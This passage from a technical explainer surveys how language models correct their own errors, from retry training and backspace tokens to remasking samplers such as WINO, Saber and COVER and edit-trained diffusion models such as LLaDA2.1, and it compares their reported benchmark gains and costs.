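Erasing mistakes worked far worse than retry training, which left them in the text. After an erasure, the model sampled again from much the same probabilities that had produced the mistake, whereas retry training changed those probabilities. A perfect error detector would have improved the erasing method considerably, so the comparison isn't a clean test of erasing. But it does suggest that being able to delete a mistake does little to help a model that hasn't learned what to write instead.

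Some of the gain may come from preventing mistakes rather than correcting them. Models whose training data had a 20% chance of a wrong start at each step retried fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. A cruder kind of training data, which used a later step of the same solution as the "mistake", still raised accuracy to about 91%. Ye and colleagues think this cruder data teaches the model not to skip steps, which would prevent mistakes as well as repair them.

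Models trained only on correct solutions were hard to teach to correct their mistakes afterwards. Fine-tuning with LoRA, a common method that saves compute by adjusting only a small set of added parameters, barely changed accuracy. Continued training of the whole network worked, but it took as much compute as training on retries from the start.

### A backspace token

In *SequenceMatch*, Cundy and Ermon (2023) gave a left-to-right model a backspace token that deletes the token before it. Deleting takes almost no computation, because the program already stores the network's results for each earlier token and only has to drop the last entry. To teach the model when to use backspace, they inserted random tokens into the training text, each followed by a backspace. They also changed the training objective to penalise the model when its own output strayed from the kind of text in the data.

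The experiment used a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Results were measured with MAUVE, which scores how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human writing, with 1 as the best score. The new method scored 0.91 and ordinary training 0.85. Adding the backspace but keeping the ordinary training objective gave 0.84, so the backspace alone brought no measurable benefit.

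A backspace also deletes only from the end of the text. To change −1 in the arithmetic example, the model would have to delete all the working that exposed the mistake, leaving it with no more information than when it made the mistake. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) describes a backtrack command that cuts the text back to an earlier point but leaves a short note about what failed.

### What reasoning training changed

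Early attempts to have models check their own work went badly. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models struggled to improve their answers without outside feedback, and that trying sometimes made them less accurate.

Developers later began training reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model writes many long attempts at a problem, and the training favours those that reach the right answer. Some reasoning models learn from attempts written by models trained this way. The reasoning these models write often contains phrases such as "Wait, let me check that".

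To find out what had changed, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same mistake in two places. In one version it appeared in the user's message, and in the other at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. Tsui defines the blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the mistake in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the mistake in the user's message)

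A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its accuracy when a mistake is its own instead of the user's. If it reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's mistake and 20% after its own, its blind spot is 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 75%. Fourteen open models without reasoning training had an average blind spot of 64.5%. Reasoning models had little or none, and a few did slightly better with their own mistakes than with the user's.

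Adding the word "Wait" after the planted mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. DeepSeek-V3, a model without reasoning training, went from 57% correct to 90%, almost level with its reasoning counterpart DeepSeek-R1 at 91%. So the ordinary model could already fix the mistake on these problems, and reasoning training mainly added the tendency to check for mistakes unprompted.

Tsui traces this blind spot to the training data. In five widely used collections of example answers, the median answer contains no correction words such as "Wait" or "However". In two collections written by reasoning models, the median answer contains 30 in one and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 examples of reasoning reduced its blind spot by 76%.

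Tsui fine-tuned Llama with LoRA, a low-compute method that had failed for Ye and colleagues. It probably worked on Llama because the model's original training text already contained many corrections, while the text used to train Ye and colleagues' models contained none. The studies also used different measures, with Tsui testing recovery from planted mistakes and Ye and colleagues testing overall accuracy.

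Planted mistakes are probably easier to spot than natural ones. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, and may have lacked the ability to recognise the rest.

Reinforcement learning doesn't automatically teach models to change their approach in useful ways. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama models with reinforcement learning and examined more than a million pieces of reasoning. The models changed their approach midway in about 6.31% of cases. These changes didn't become more frequent with training, and accuracy was usually lower when they occurred. The lower accuracy may be partly because models change approach more often on hard problems.

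Telling the model to reconsider when it was uncertain raised its score by 8.41 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. Most of the evidence comes from a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had gained only four points in mathematics from its training, so it may have little relevance to large reasoning models.

### How often reasoning models catch their errors

Published rates run from under 2% to over 80%, mainly because researchers count different things.

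In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied eight reasoning models, with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. They marked every point where a model arrived at a possible answer and compared each answer with the next. Reconsidering left the answer unchanged more than 90% of the time, and for most models it turned a wrong answer into a right one less than 2% of the time.

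A small gain in accuracy from reconsidering can mean that a model fixed a larger share of its wrong answers. If a model gets 80% of its first answers right and reconsidering adds 3 points, it has repaired a net 15% of its wrong answers. Comparing first and reconsidered answers also misses corrections made before the first complete answer. If the model fixes a slip halfway through a calculation and gets the right result, that counts as a successful first try.

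Kang and colleagues then trained two ordinary models on reasoning cut off at different points, from the first answer to the sixth, keeping the number of tokens the same. Models trained on the most reconsideration scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the least. Nearly all of the gain, 3.75 points, came from better first answers, and only 0.3 from later corrections. As with retry training, training on more checking seems to have improved the models' first attempts more than their ability to correct them.

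Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the models' reasoning. Qwen3-4B corrected its reasoning in 42.7% of cases on school problems and 81.9% on harder ones. Three versions of DeepSeek-R1 did so in fewer than 6% of cases on the school problems.

Recovery also depends on the type of task. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) counts a recovery when a model reaches the right answer despite at least one detected failure in its reasoning. Reasoning models recovered two to three times as often as ordinary ones on tasks that reward step-by-step calculation, but less often on LogiQA2, a logic test.

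*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) examines four ordinary models and concludes that they fail mainly because they don't detect errors as they write. But even when they had the error's location, they solved fewer than 40% of the problems.

Mistakes by agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, are harder to correct because they can have effects outside the text. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents working on web tasks recovered from 66 of 201 errors without help. *SecondChance* (2026) distinguishes correcting an error from recovering completely. Its best model, GPT-6.1-sol, recovered completely in 16% of cases on its own and 27% with a repair plan. An agent that has sent an email to the wrong person can send it again to the right one, but the wrong person has still received it. Revising the text in place would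 help only before the agent acted.

### Clean answers after faulty reasoning

A reasoning model writes its reasoning first and then a separate answer. It writes the answer with the question and all the reasoning in its context, so it can leave out the false starts. If Gemma 4 had been allowed to think about the arithmetic problem, −1 might have appeared in its reasoning, but the reply could have given only −25. Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma both keep the reasoning in a separate channel, and Google DeepMind tells developers to drop old reasoning from the conversation before the user's next turn. The mistake is then absent from the rest of the conversation, even though the model itself never deleted any text.

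A model's final answer normally repeats the last conclusion of its reasoning. When Kang and colleagues cut the reasoning off at an interim answer and had the model reply, it gave a different answer in fewer than 0.5% of cases.

Phan and colleagues found an exception. On school problems with a planted mistake, the DeepSeek models gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases, even though their reasoning had ended on a wrong one. In one case, the reasoning ended on $20, but the reply gave the correct answer, $18, without mentioning an error. The effect also appeared on newly written problems, so the models hadn't simply memorised the answers. It persisted when the researchers hid the question, which made it harder for the model to solve the problem again.

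The models rarely answered correctly when their own reasoning had ended wrongly. This happened on at most 1.9% of all questions, the rate for the smallest DeepSeek model on school problems. That model answered correctly on about 11% of the questions where its reasoning ended wrongly. A model would rarely write 3 + 4 = 6 by itself, so an inserted error of that kind probably stands out more than the model's own mistakes.

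### What each method costs

| Method | What happens to the mistake | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Appended correction | It stays in the text | Extra tokens and a longer context |
| Second draft | It stays in the first draft | Writing the answer again |
| Backspace | The model deletes it and everything after it | Rewriting what it deleted |
| Revision within a block | The model replaces it | Processing the whole block again at every step |

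Appended corrections use a lot of computation, mainly because models check so much that was already right. In the models Kang and colleagues studied, everything after the first answer used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The network also has to process the abandoned attempts when generating every later token. Stopping the reasoning once a few plausible answers had appeared saved 24.5% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by no more than 2.9 points.

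Revision within a block adds no text, but it repeats computation. For a single user, one DiffusionGemma pass over 256 positions takes 3.2 times as long as Gemma 4 takes to write one token. The five passes for the −25 reply therefore took about as long as Gemma 4 needs to write 16 tokens, which is very fast for a full reply that includes its working.

With thinking on, DiffusionGemma used fewer tokens than Gemma 4 but more computation. It averaged 4,001 tokens per answer across seven benchmarks, compared with 7,207 for Gemma 4, but it processed each position about 12 times. That comes to about 48,000 positions per answer, nearly seven times as many as Gemma 4. Those passes also produce the first draft, so revision accounts for only part of the computation.

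In long answers, DiffusionGemma also has to append corrections for mistakes in finished blocks, just as Gemma 4 does.

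## Tests of revision added to a finished model

A plain masked model such as LLaDA or Dream can revise its text without being retrained. The network fills whatever blanks it receives, so the sampler only has to turn a written token back into a blank and run the network again. Several research groups have built samplers that do this. Their experiments can compare the same network with and without revision, so differences in training can't explain the result.

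The difficulty is choosing which tokens to mask again. A masked model is trained only to predict masked tokens, so the probability it assigns to a token it can already see is a poor guide to whether that token is right.

### Reopening by chance or by confidence

The simplest choice is to reopen tokens at random. Wang, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling*, built a sampler called ReMDM on this idea. Let αₜ be the share of positions that should hold tokens at time t, and αₛ the share after the next step. In that step, each written token becomes a blank with probability σₜ, and each blank receives a token with probability

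(αₛ − (1 − σₜ) × αₜ) / (1 − αₜ)

Setting σₜ to 0 gives plain masked diffusion. Suppose 50 of 100 positions hold tokens, the schedule requires 60 after the next step, and σₜ is 0.1. On average, the program blanks 5 tokens and fills 15 of the 50 blanks, where plain masked diffusion would fill 10. Both methods end up with 60 tokens, so the network receives the same share of blanks as it would without remasking. This is the main reason Wang and colleagues expect an already trained network to handle remasking. The largest possible σₜ here is 0.8, because the program would then have to fill all 50 blanks to reach 60 tokens.

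Wang and colleagues also tried reopening low-confidence tokens more often, and using a "loop" that drafts most of the text, then reopens and refills parts of it over many steps. They tested ReMDM on LLaDA with answers of up to 32 tokens. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose from 45.2% to 46.1%, a small gain but larger than the 0.2-point margin of error. ReMDM's bigger improvements were in the quality of free text.

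*MDPO* proposes a method called running confidence remasking, which records the highest confidence the network has assigned to a prediction at each position. In each round, the sampler blanks the positions with the lowest recorded confidence, and the number of blanks shrinks on LLaDA's usual schedule. A token accepted early with a confidence of 0.4 can therefore be blanked again once other positions have higher recorded confidence.

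With the same number of rounds as LLaDA's own rule, this method scored higher in ten of twelve comparisons on MATH-500 and Countdown, the same in one and lower in one. The largest gain was on Countdown, from 14.8% to 32.8%, when the sampler treated all 512 positions as one block and used 64 rounds. On MATH-500 the gains ranged from 0 to 5.4 points. The method can only revise tokens that had low confidence from the start, because a position's recorded confidence never falls. If the network was 90% confident in "Eight" before it wrote the numbers of apples, "Eight" would probably stay.

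*Saber* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for tokens that have become less plausible as the text around them filled in. In each round, it fills every blank where the network's confidence is at least the average confidence earlier tokens had when they were written. It then reopens the tokens whose confidence has fallen most since the previous round. It always reopens at least one, and reopens more after filling many. This could catch "Eight", but it relies on the network's confidence in tokens it can see, and training never made that confidence reliable.

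### WINO and its shadow positions

A better check is to hide a token and see whether the network would predict it again. Checking tokens one at a time would take an extra run of the network for each. *Wide-In, Narrow-Out* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a sampler, WINO, that checks a whole block in the same run that fills new blanks. WINO adds a second set of blanks at the end of the text, one for each position in the current block and with the same position numbers. Each of these "shadow" positions can use all the text except the token it is checking. The original positions can't use the shadow positions, so their predictions don't change.

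WINO has two thresholds. The drafting threshold τ₁ is between 0.5 and 0.7, and the checking threshold τ₂ is 0.9. Each round goes as follows:

1. Run the network once on the text and the shadow positions.
2. Fill every blank in the block where the likeliest token has a probability above τ₁. If there is none, fill the blank with the most confident prediction.
3. For each token that was there before this round, look up the probability that its shadow position gives it. If this is below τ₂, blank the token.
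4. If step 3 would blank at least as many tokens as the previous round filled, blank only those with the lowest probabilities, and one fewer than the previous round filled.
5. When no blanks remain, freeze the block and start the next one.

Without step 4, the program could blank and refill the same tokens forever.

For "Eight apples four red three green", the model uses "□ apples four red three green" at the first shadow position and might give "Eight" a probability of 0.05. WINO would then blank "Eight", and the model could write "Seven" in the next round.

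Hong and colleagues give a real example of this kind. The problem is to find the total age of three sisters aged 16 and two brothers, one of whom is 12 and half as old as the other. LLaDA's usual sampler fixed the total at 96 before writing the steps that lead to it, then filled in that both brothers are 24. WINO's draft had a total of 86 after 42 rounds and the correct total, 84, after 51.

The gap between the thresholds also causes waste. If the network gives a token a probability of 0.8 whenever its position is blank, that is high enough for WINO to write the token but too low to keep it, so WINO may blank the token and write it straight back.

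### Tokens that come back unchanged

In *Stop the Flip-Flop*, Xiang, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that when a sampler blanks (remasks) a token, it usually writes the same token back later. They call this a flip-flop. On LLaDA, flip-flops made up 89% of WINO's remasks and more than 99% of Saber's. On Dream, they made up 97% of WINO's and 99% of Saber's. Flip-flops slow generation because the sampler has to fill the same position twice. While the position is blank, the network also has less text to use when it predicts the other tokens.

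Their own sampler, COVER, checks only a few tokens per round. It prefers tokens that look doubtful and that many of the remaining blanks depend on. During the check, it reuses the results the network computed for those tokens in the previous round, so that the network can still use them when predicting the rest of the text. COVER keeps a token if the new prediction matches it, replaces it if the network confidently predicts a different one, and otherwise blanks the position.

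About three quarters of COVER's revisions changed the token, but it made very few revisions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python programming problems, and MATH-500, it averaged 1.27 revisions per answer with LLaDA and 0.23 with Dream. WINO averaged 18 remasks with LLaDA and 26 with Dream. Excluding revisions that restored the same token, WINO changed about 1.9 tokens per answer with LLaDA and 0.8 with Dream, while COVER changed 1.0 and 0.2. With so few real changes, revision has little opportunity to raise accuracy.

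### The gains the authors reported

The papers on WINO, Saber and COVER all report higher accuracy than the usual sampler in far fewer rounds. The results below are for the same 8-billion-parameter version of LLaDA on HumanEval and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The usual sampler writes one token per round and takes 256 rounds.

| Method | Test | Usual sampler | With revision | Rounds with revision |
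|---|---|---|---|---|
| WINO | GSM8K | 73.2% | 75.8% | 42 |
| WINO | HumanEval | 37.8% | 42.1% | 93 |
| Saber | HumanEval | 43.3% | 45.1% | 119 |
| COVER | GSM8K | 74.9% | 77.3% | 52 |
| COVER | HumanEval | 39.6% | 40.2% | 96 |

On HumanEval, the usual sampler's score varies by 5.5 points between papers, which is more than any of the gains from revision. The papers used different settings, including different block lengths. Saber's gain is three more problems solved, and COVER's is one more.

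The comparison also changes two things at once. WINO reopens tokens, and it fills every blank that passes a threshold, while the usual sampler fills blanks one at a time. Fast-dLLM, an earlier sampler, also fills blanks by threshold but never reopens them, so it is the natural baseline for measuring what revision adds.

Hong and colleagues ran WINO without its check, which makes it much like Fast-dLLM. With a threshold of 0.9, this version scored 72.3% on GSM8K in 81 rounds, 3.5 points below the full method. When Dong and colleagues removed remasking from Saber, its HumanEval score fell from 45.1% to 35.2%, but the number of rounds also fell from 119 to 66, so some of the loss probably comes from filling blanks too fast. When they held the number of rounds at 256, adding remasking to one-token-per-round writing raised the score from 43.3% to 44.5%, a gain of two problems.

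Dong and colleagues also tested ReMDM, which scored 20.7% on HumanEval in 128 rounds. Filling the two blanks the model was most confident about in each round scored 34.8%, also in 128 rounds. Filling blanks in random order scored 14.6% even with 256 rounds, so ReMDM's remasking probably can't make up for a poor choice of which blanks to fill first.

### The re-evaluation

Frković, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Re-evaluating Confidence Remasking in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared WINO, Saber and COVER with Fast-dLLM. They used LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B on GSM8K, MATH-500, HumanEval and MBPP (another set of Python problems). Every answer had 256 positions, and the samplers always chose the most likely token.

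Each sampler can trade accuracy for speed, so a comparison at one setting can mislead. Frković and colleagues ran Fast-dLLM, WINO and COVER with five filling thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9, and Saber with three remasking budgets. They plotted accuracy against the number of times the network ran and compared the curves. They tested blocks of 32 tokens, the usual length for models like LLaDA, and blocks of 128, the main setting in WINO's original tests.

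With blocks of 32, none of the three methods clearly beat Fast-dLLM. Averaged over the four benchmarks, WINO's best accuracy was about 0.4 points higher than Fast-dLLM's on LLaDA and 0.5 higher on Dream. COVER's was about 0.7 points lower on LLaDA and 0.8 higher on Dream, and Saber's average on Dream matched Fast-dLLM's. These differences are well within chance, since a score of 40% on HumanEval has a standard error of nearly 4 points.

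On most benchmarks, all three methods also took longer than Fast-dLLM to reach their best accuracy. WINO has to process the shadow positions in every round, so with the same filling threshold it took up to 1.3 times as long as Fast-dLLM.

With blocks of 128, WINO's average gain rose to about 1.3 points on LLaDA and 1.5 on Dream. Its gain on GSM8K with LLaDA was 3.6 points, close to the 3.5 that Hong and colleagues measured. COVER gained 0.8 points on LLaDA but lost 5.7 on Dream, and Saber scored slightly below Fast-dLLM on both.

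But WINO with blocks of 128 still had lower accuracy than Fast-dLLM with blocks of 32. Long blocks harm these models by distorting their confidence in the end-of-text marker, which leads a sampler guided by confidence to fill positions in a bad order. WINO repairs some of this damage, but shortening the blocks avoids more of it and requires nothing extra.

Hong and colleagues' own results follow the same pattern. When they treated all 256 positions as one block, LLaDA's GSM8K score fell to 34.3%, and WINO raised it to 58.2%. This is WINO's largest gain on GSM8K, but 58.2% is 15 points below the usual sampler's score with blocks of 128.

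Frković and colleagues did not test ReMDM or running confidence remasking. The main results in *MDPO* come from blocks of 128 and 512, so some of its gains may also come from repairing damage caused by long blocks.

### Why revision changed so little

Frković and colleagues tested whether WINO failed because its shadow positions are a poor substitute for hiding each token. They built a version that hides each candidate token in turn and reruns the network, which takes about 14 times as many runs. On HumanEval it was no more accurate than ordinary WINO, and the two versions agreed on the most likely token more than 96% of the time, so the shadow positions work as intended. A third version relied on the network's confidence in the tokens it could see and did no better than Fast-dLLM, so some way of hiding each token during the check is necessary.

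Flip-flops were again very common. Depending on the filling threshold, about 75% to 90% of the tokens that WINO blanked on LLaDA came back unchanged, and about 80% to 95% on Dream. Frković and colleagues tested several possible causes:

- **Neighbouring tokens.** Later tokens may have adapted to the original one and now point back to it. But blanking nearby tokens too, or tokens from the same round and the next, didn't reduce flip-flops and sometimes lowered accuracy.
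- **Always choosing the likeliest token.** Drawing the new token at random reduced flip-flops only slightly and didn't improve accuracy.
- **WINO's other settings.** Changing the checking threshold, the limit on remasking or the rule for reopening tokens made no meaningful difference.

They conclude that the model is the bottleneck. WINO finds the same doubtful positions as the check that takes more computation, but the network can't produce better replacements. The left-to-right models of Ye and colleagues had a similar problem. After a program erased their mistakes, they sampled again from much the same probabilities.

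A flip-flop can be correct, since a token that was right should come back. Frković and colleagues found similar rates in correct and incorrect answers (75% and 78% on GSM8K). But most tokens in a wrong answer are still fine, so these rates don't show how often the network restores a mistake. Their test of neighbouring tokens also leaves most of the text in place. In the siblings example, blanking "96" would achieve little while the text still says that both brothers are 24.

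### Where remasking helped

The clearest benefits came when the sampler introduced mistakes that the network could detect. Frković and colleagues sampled tokens from LLaDA at a temperature of 0.8, which produces less likely tokens more often than greedy choice does. WINO raised pass@1 by about 2.6 points over Fast-dLLM. It blanked only about 4% of positions, but the network's predictions had been very uncertain at those positions and were much more certain when it filled them again.

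This advantage shrank to about 0.7 points at pass@64, partly because WINO made the answers less varied. At a temperature of 1.5, the gains were 1.6 points at pass@1 and 0.3 at pass@64. Some of the benefit probably comes from removing unlucky draws, which a lower temperature would also prevent.

WINO helped more on top of dUltra, a version of LLaDA with an added component that learns when to fill each blank. The component computes a probability for each blank, and the sampler fills the blank with that probability. With blocks of 32, adding WINO raised accuracy by about 3.2 points on average over the four benchmarks and took only about two extra runs of the network. dUltra reaches about 80% on GSM8K in 20 runs, while Fast-dLLM needs about 50, so dUltra probably makes more mistakes that revision can fix. As with "she sell", revision here largely repairs errors caused by writing in parallel.

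### Why the authors point to training

Frković and colleagues suggest that masked training gives the network a strong tendency to only fill blanks, and that a new sampler can't easily override it. Every visible token is also correct during training, so the network isn't trained to allow for errors in the text around a blank, which can occur when it revises its own draft. They expect effective revision to require retraining or a switch to uniform diffusion.

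Kuleshov and colleagues, who include three of ReMDM's authors, still recommend remasking in their later survey as one way to correct errors, alongside fine-tuning and uniform diffusion. They consider error correction especially important for fast generation, which is consistent with the dUltra result.

Zeng, Hong and colleagues (2026), who also developed WINO, had already turned to training a month before the re-evaluation. In *Roll Out and Roll Back*, they attribute the loss of quality in fast generation to a mismatch between training, which blanks tokens at random, and generation, where some tokens need to be filled in before others. Their method, WINO+, runs WINO on training problems and keeps the correct answers. For each token, it records the round after which the token no longer changed. It then trains LLaDA to fill blanks in that order and penalises confident wrong guesses at positions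 that should be filled later.

WINO+ raised accuracy on GSM8K from WINO's 75.8% to 76.6%, and on Countdown from 33.2% to 48.1%. Its training included problems of both kinds, which may explain part of the improvement. But accuracy also rose by 3.8 and 6.7 points on two sets of general-knowledge questions that were not in the training data, and the model solved one more HumanEval problem. The trained model learned from WINO's revisions which blanks to leave until later. It needs no shadow positions and never reopens a token.

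## Experiments in training models to revise

Instead of only changing the sampler, developers can put errors into the training text and teach the model to correct them.

A model trained to revise has usually also seen more data, so a fair baseline needs the same data and computation without the revision. Revision may also only fix errors caused by writing many tokens at once. To show that it raises the best accuracy a model can reach, a study has to compare it with writing fewer tokens at a time.

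### Replacement in LLaDA2.1

In *LLaDA2.1*, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2026) built replacement editing into two masked models, "mini" with 16 billion parameters and "flash" with 100 billion. They trained the models on text in which some tokens were blanked, others were swapped for random ones, and the rest were left unchanged. The models had to predict the original token in all three cases, so they learned to fill blanks, correct wrong tokens and keep right ones.

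During generation, the network computes the likeliest token v at every position in the current block, along with its probability p. The program then applies two thresholds:

- It fills a blank with v if p is above τ_mask.
- It replaces a written token with v if v is a different token and p is above τ_edit.

In the settings recommended for accuracy, τ_mask is 0.7 and τ_edit is 0.5. If the network gives "Seven" a probability of 0.8 as the first word of "Eight apples four red three green", the program replaces "Eight" with "Seven" in a single step.

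The models have two modes. Speedy Mode has a lower threshold for filling blanks than Quality Mode and relies on later replacements to correct mistakes. The table gives average scores on 33 benchmarks, with tokens per forward pass in brackets. LLaDA2.0 is the previous version, which could not edit.

| Size | LLaDA2.0 | LLaDA2.1, Speedy Mode | LLaDA2.1, Quality Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini | 63.4 (2.6) | 62.1 (5.3) | 63.9 (3.1) |
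| flash | 72.4 (3.1) | 72.3 (5.9) | 73.5 (3.6) |

The clearest gain is in speed. In Speedy Mode, flash produced nearly twice as many tokens per pass as LLaDA2.0 and scored almost the same. Quality Mode raised the average score by 1.1 points for flash and 0.5 for mini, but Bie and colleagues also added a stage of reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of revision. Flash in Quality Mode scored below LLaDA2.0 on five of the eight coding benchmarks.

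*Remask, Don't Replace* contains a cleaner test, which compares the same finished mini model with editing on and off, so the training is identical. On GSM8K's school math problems, accuracy was 86.6% without editing and 89.5% with it, for about the same number of runs of the network. But the model wrote nearly four tokens per run in both cases, so the test doesn't show what it would have scored without editing if it had written fewer tokens per run.

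Bie and colleagues present editing as a way to fix errors caused by parallel writing. They note that left-to-right models are less prone to compounding errors and can correct themselves while reasoning.

They also tested Multiple Block Editing, which lets the model return to earlier blocks after writing later ones, where finished blocks would otherwise be frozen. In Speedy Mode, this raised scores for both model sizes, most clearly on reasoning and coding, and slowed generation slightly.

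### Blanking instead of replacing

LLaDA2.1 corrects a token only when it assigns a high probability to one particular alternative. Yao (2026), in *Targeted Remasking*, gives the example "He felt very purple". The mini model gave "purple" a probability of only 0.00002, but it left the word in place because the probability was spread across "sad" (0.12), "happy" (0.11) and other words, none of which came near the threshold of 0.5.

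A wrong replacement can also mislead the model about the rest of the text. Yao measured this effect with the sentence "I went to ___ and visited the ___ Tower", by changing the first gap and recording the model's prediction for the second:

| First gap | Prediction for the second gap |
|---|---|
| France | "Eiffel", 0.97 |
| a blank | "Eiffel", 0.82 |
| banana | "Eiffel", 0.33 |
| Japan | "Tokyo", 0.91 |

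If the right word is "France", leaving a blank makes the model somewhat less confident, but writing "Japan" leads it to make a second mistake that fits the first. Each wrong word then makes the other seem more likely to the model, and later rounds may never correct either.

Yao instead blanks any token whose probability falls below 0.3 and lets the model fill it in again later. In one reading-comprehension problem, the correct answer is 857. LLaDA2.1's own rule changed the "8" to "6" before the model had written the other digits, and the result was 657. With Yao's rule, the program blanked the "8", and the model filled in "5" and "7" and then gave "8" a probability of 0.94.

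This rule can be applied to LLaDA2.1 without further training, but it doesn't suit plain masked models, because their confidence in visible tokens is unreliable. In *Remask, Don't Replace*, another paper by Yao, a similar rule made almost no difference to LLaDA (73.3% to 73.4% on GSM8K) or Dream (79.5% to 79.2%).

The largest gain in *Targeted Remasking* was on CMATH, a set of 1,098 Chinese primary-school problems, where the mini model's accuracy rose from 82.33% to 88.25%. With the original rule, the model got 194 problems wrong. In 155 of these, it found the right result in its working but then corrupted the final answer, for example by writing 188 instead of 18. Blanking repaired 92 of these 155 answers, though about 28 others became corrupted. Reasoning errors barely changed, falling from 39 to 38.

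Blanking therefore helped the model write down answers it had already found, but did almost nothing when its reasoning was wrong. Yao chose the settings using 100 problems from the CMATH test itself. The gain also depends heavily on the set-up. In *Remask, Don't Replace*, the same model ran on different software and scored 92.26% with replacement and 92.35% with blanking, a difference of one problem. It made only 85 errors there with replacement, so at least 70 of the 155 corrupted answers probably came from the software, prompts or scoring, not replacement itself.

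Results on code differ just as much. On HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with stricter tests, blanking lowered the score from 64% to 61% in *Targeted Remasking* but raised it from 77% to 80% in *Remask, Don't Replace*.

In *Remask, Don't Replace*, blanking beat replacement on 15 of the 17 benchmarks. The average gain was just under 0.9 points, and blanking needed 2.0 to 3.1 times as many runs of the network. Extra computation alone doesn't seem to explain the gain, because on the five benchmarks where Yao tried it, neither filling blanks more cautiously nor editing more aggressively made replacement match blanking. This is fairly good evidence that the method of revision affects the best accuracy a model can reach, but the comparison doesn't include slow writing that never revises.

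Choosing the right tokens to blank may mainly save computation. On GSM8K, blanking tokens at random reached about the same accuracy as blanking the improbable ones, but it took five times as many runs.

### Training on the model's own errors

The random words in LLaDA2.1's training text resemble "banana" in the tower sentence. They make the model less certain without steering it toward any particular wrong answer. The model's own errors are more like "Japan", because they fit the surrounding text, and the model hasn't been trained to correct such errors.

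Yao (2026), in *Self-Generated Error Training for Token Editing in Diffusion Language Models*, closes this gap by having the model supply the errors:

1. The program blanks 30% to 80% of a training text.
2. The current model predicts the missing tokens, and the program writes some of these predictions into the text.
3. The model then trains on the result. It learns to correct the predictions that were wrong, keep those that were right, and fill the remaining blanks.

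About 5% of the inserted tokens are still random. Yao trained the mini model this way with LoRA on 50,000 English educational web pages and did not change how it generates text.

Accuracy on CMATH rose from 82.33% to 87.80%, although the training text contained no Chinese mathematics. One problem was to find how far a bus goes in 24 hours if it travels 480 km in 8. The original model calculated 1,440 km but then gave 4,440 as its answer, while the retrained model gave 1,440. Accuracy also rose by 1.6 points on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, and by 0.9 points on the factual questions of TriviaQA. Both versions solved nine of the 30 competition problems in AIME 2025.

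The retrained model also made fewer edits on all four benchmarks. On CMATH, the average fell from 11.9 to 7.5 edits per answer. Some of the original model's edits were evidently harmful. On one TriviaQA question about dog breeds, it wrote 7,819 tokens of repeated corrections without reaching an answer, while the retrained model answered "labrador".

The study compared the retrained model with the released model, which had no extra training, so some of the gain could come from the additional training itself. Yao acknowledges the need for a control trained on the same pages with random errors and the same computation. On CMATH the retrained model also ran the network 2.5 times as often, partly because its answers were longer. The CMATH score before retraining, 82.33%, is the same as in *Targeted Remasking*, so both methods were probably repairing many of the same corrupted answers. The AIME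 score did not change, which also suggests that the training did little for reasoning.

### Learning to detect errors

Some researchers train models more directly to detect errors. RemeDi, a 9-billion-parameter model with "self-reflective remasking", learns a confidence score for each token through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In each round, its program keeps the highest-scoring tokens in the block and blanks the rest. When *Remask, Don't Replace* replaced this method with the simple probability rule, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 86.3% to 87.0% with half as many runs. Backplay, as Yao describes it, leaves the generating model unchanged and trains a small corrector on that model's errors.

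Zhang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reflective Masking Elicits Reasoning in Mask Diffusion Models*, trained LLaDA to predict a blank in place of any wrong token in its input. During generation, a token is turned back into a blank, to be filled again, if LLaDA gives the blank a higher probability than that token. The wrong tokens used in training include plausible guesses from an unmodified copy of LLaDA.

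In the paper's example, the model revised its reasoning as well as its final answer. The problem is to write −4 < 2(x − 1) < 8 in the form a < x < b and find a + b. The model first wrote −2 + 4 = 2. It later blanked the −2 and the 4, replaced them with −1 and 5, corrected the sum to 4, and then corrected its final answer.

The results below compare this method with ordinary fine-tuning, a much better baseline than the original model alone:

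| Benchmark | Original LLaDA | Ordinary fine-tuning | Reflective masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 19.4% | 22.4% | 24.8% |
| MBPP (Python) | 28.0% | 30.6% | 39.4% |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 73.7% | 81.3% | 86.1% |

For the ARC-Challenge result in the last row, Zhang and colleagues used the ordinary multiple-choice test, without any revision, and their method still beat ordinary fine-tuning by 4.8 points. Training to detect errors seems to have improved the model's first predictions, as retry training did for left-to-right models. The same effect may explain some of the results in the other two rows, including part of the large gain on MBPP.

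A model that blanks out its mistakes can repeat them because it no longer has a record of them. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues gave the network a compressed record of what each position had held. In a small model repairing Sudoku boards with 4 to 20 wrong cells, this raised the share of boards restored exactly from 82.4% to 93.4%.

### The cost of a missing word

Replacement and blanking both leave every token at its position. If a draft omits a word, everything after it is one place too far left. Suppose a block holds eight words and should read "Seven apples four red three green in total", but the model left out "four" and started its next sentence early:

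"Seven apples red three green in total and"

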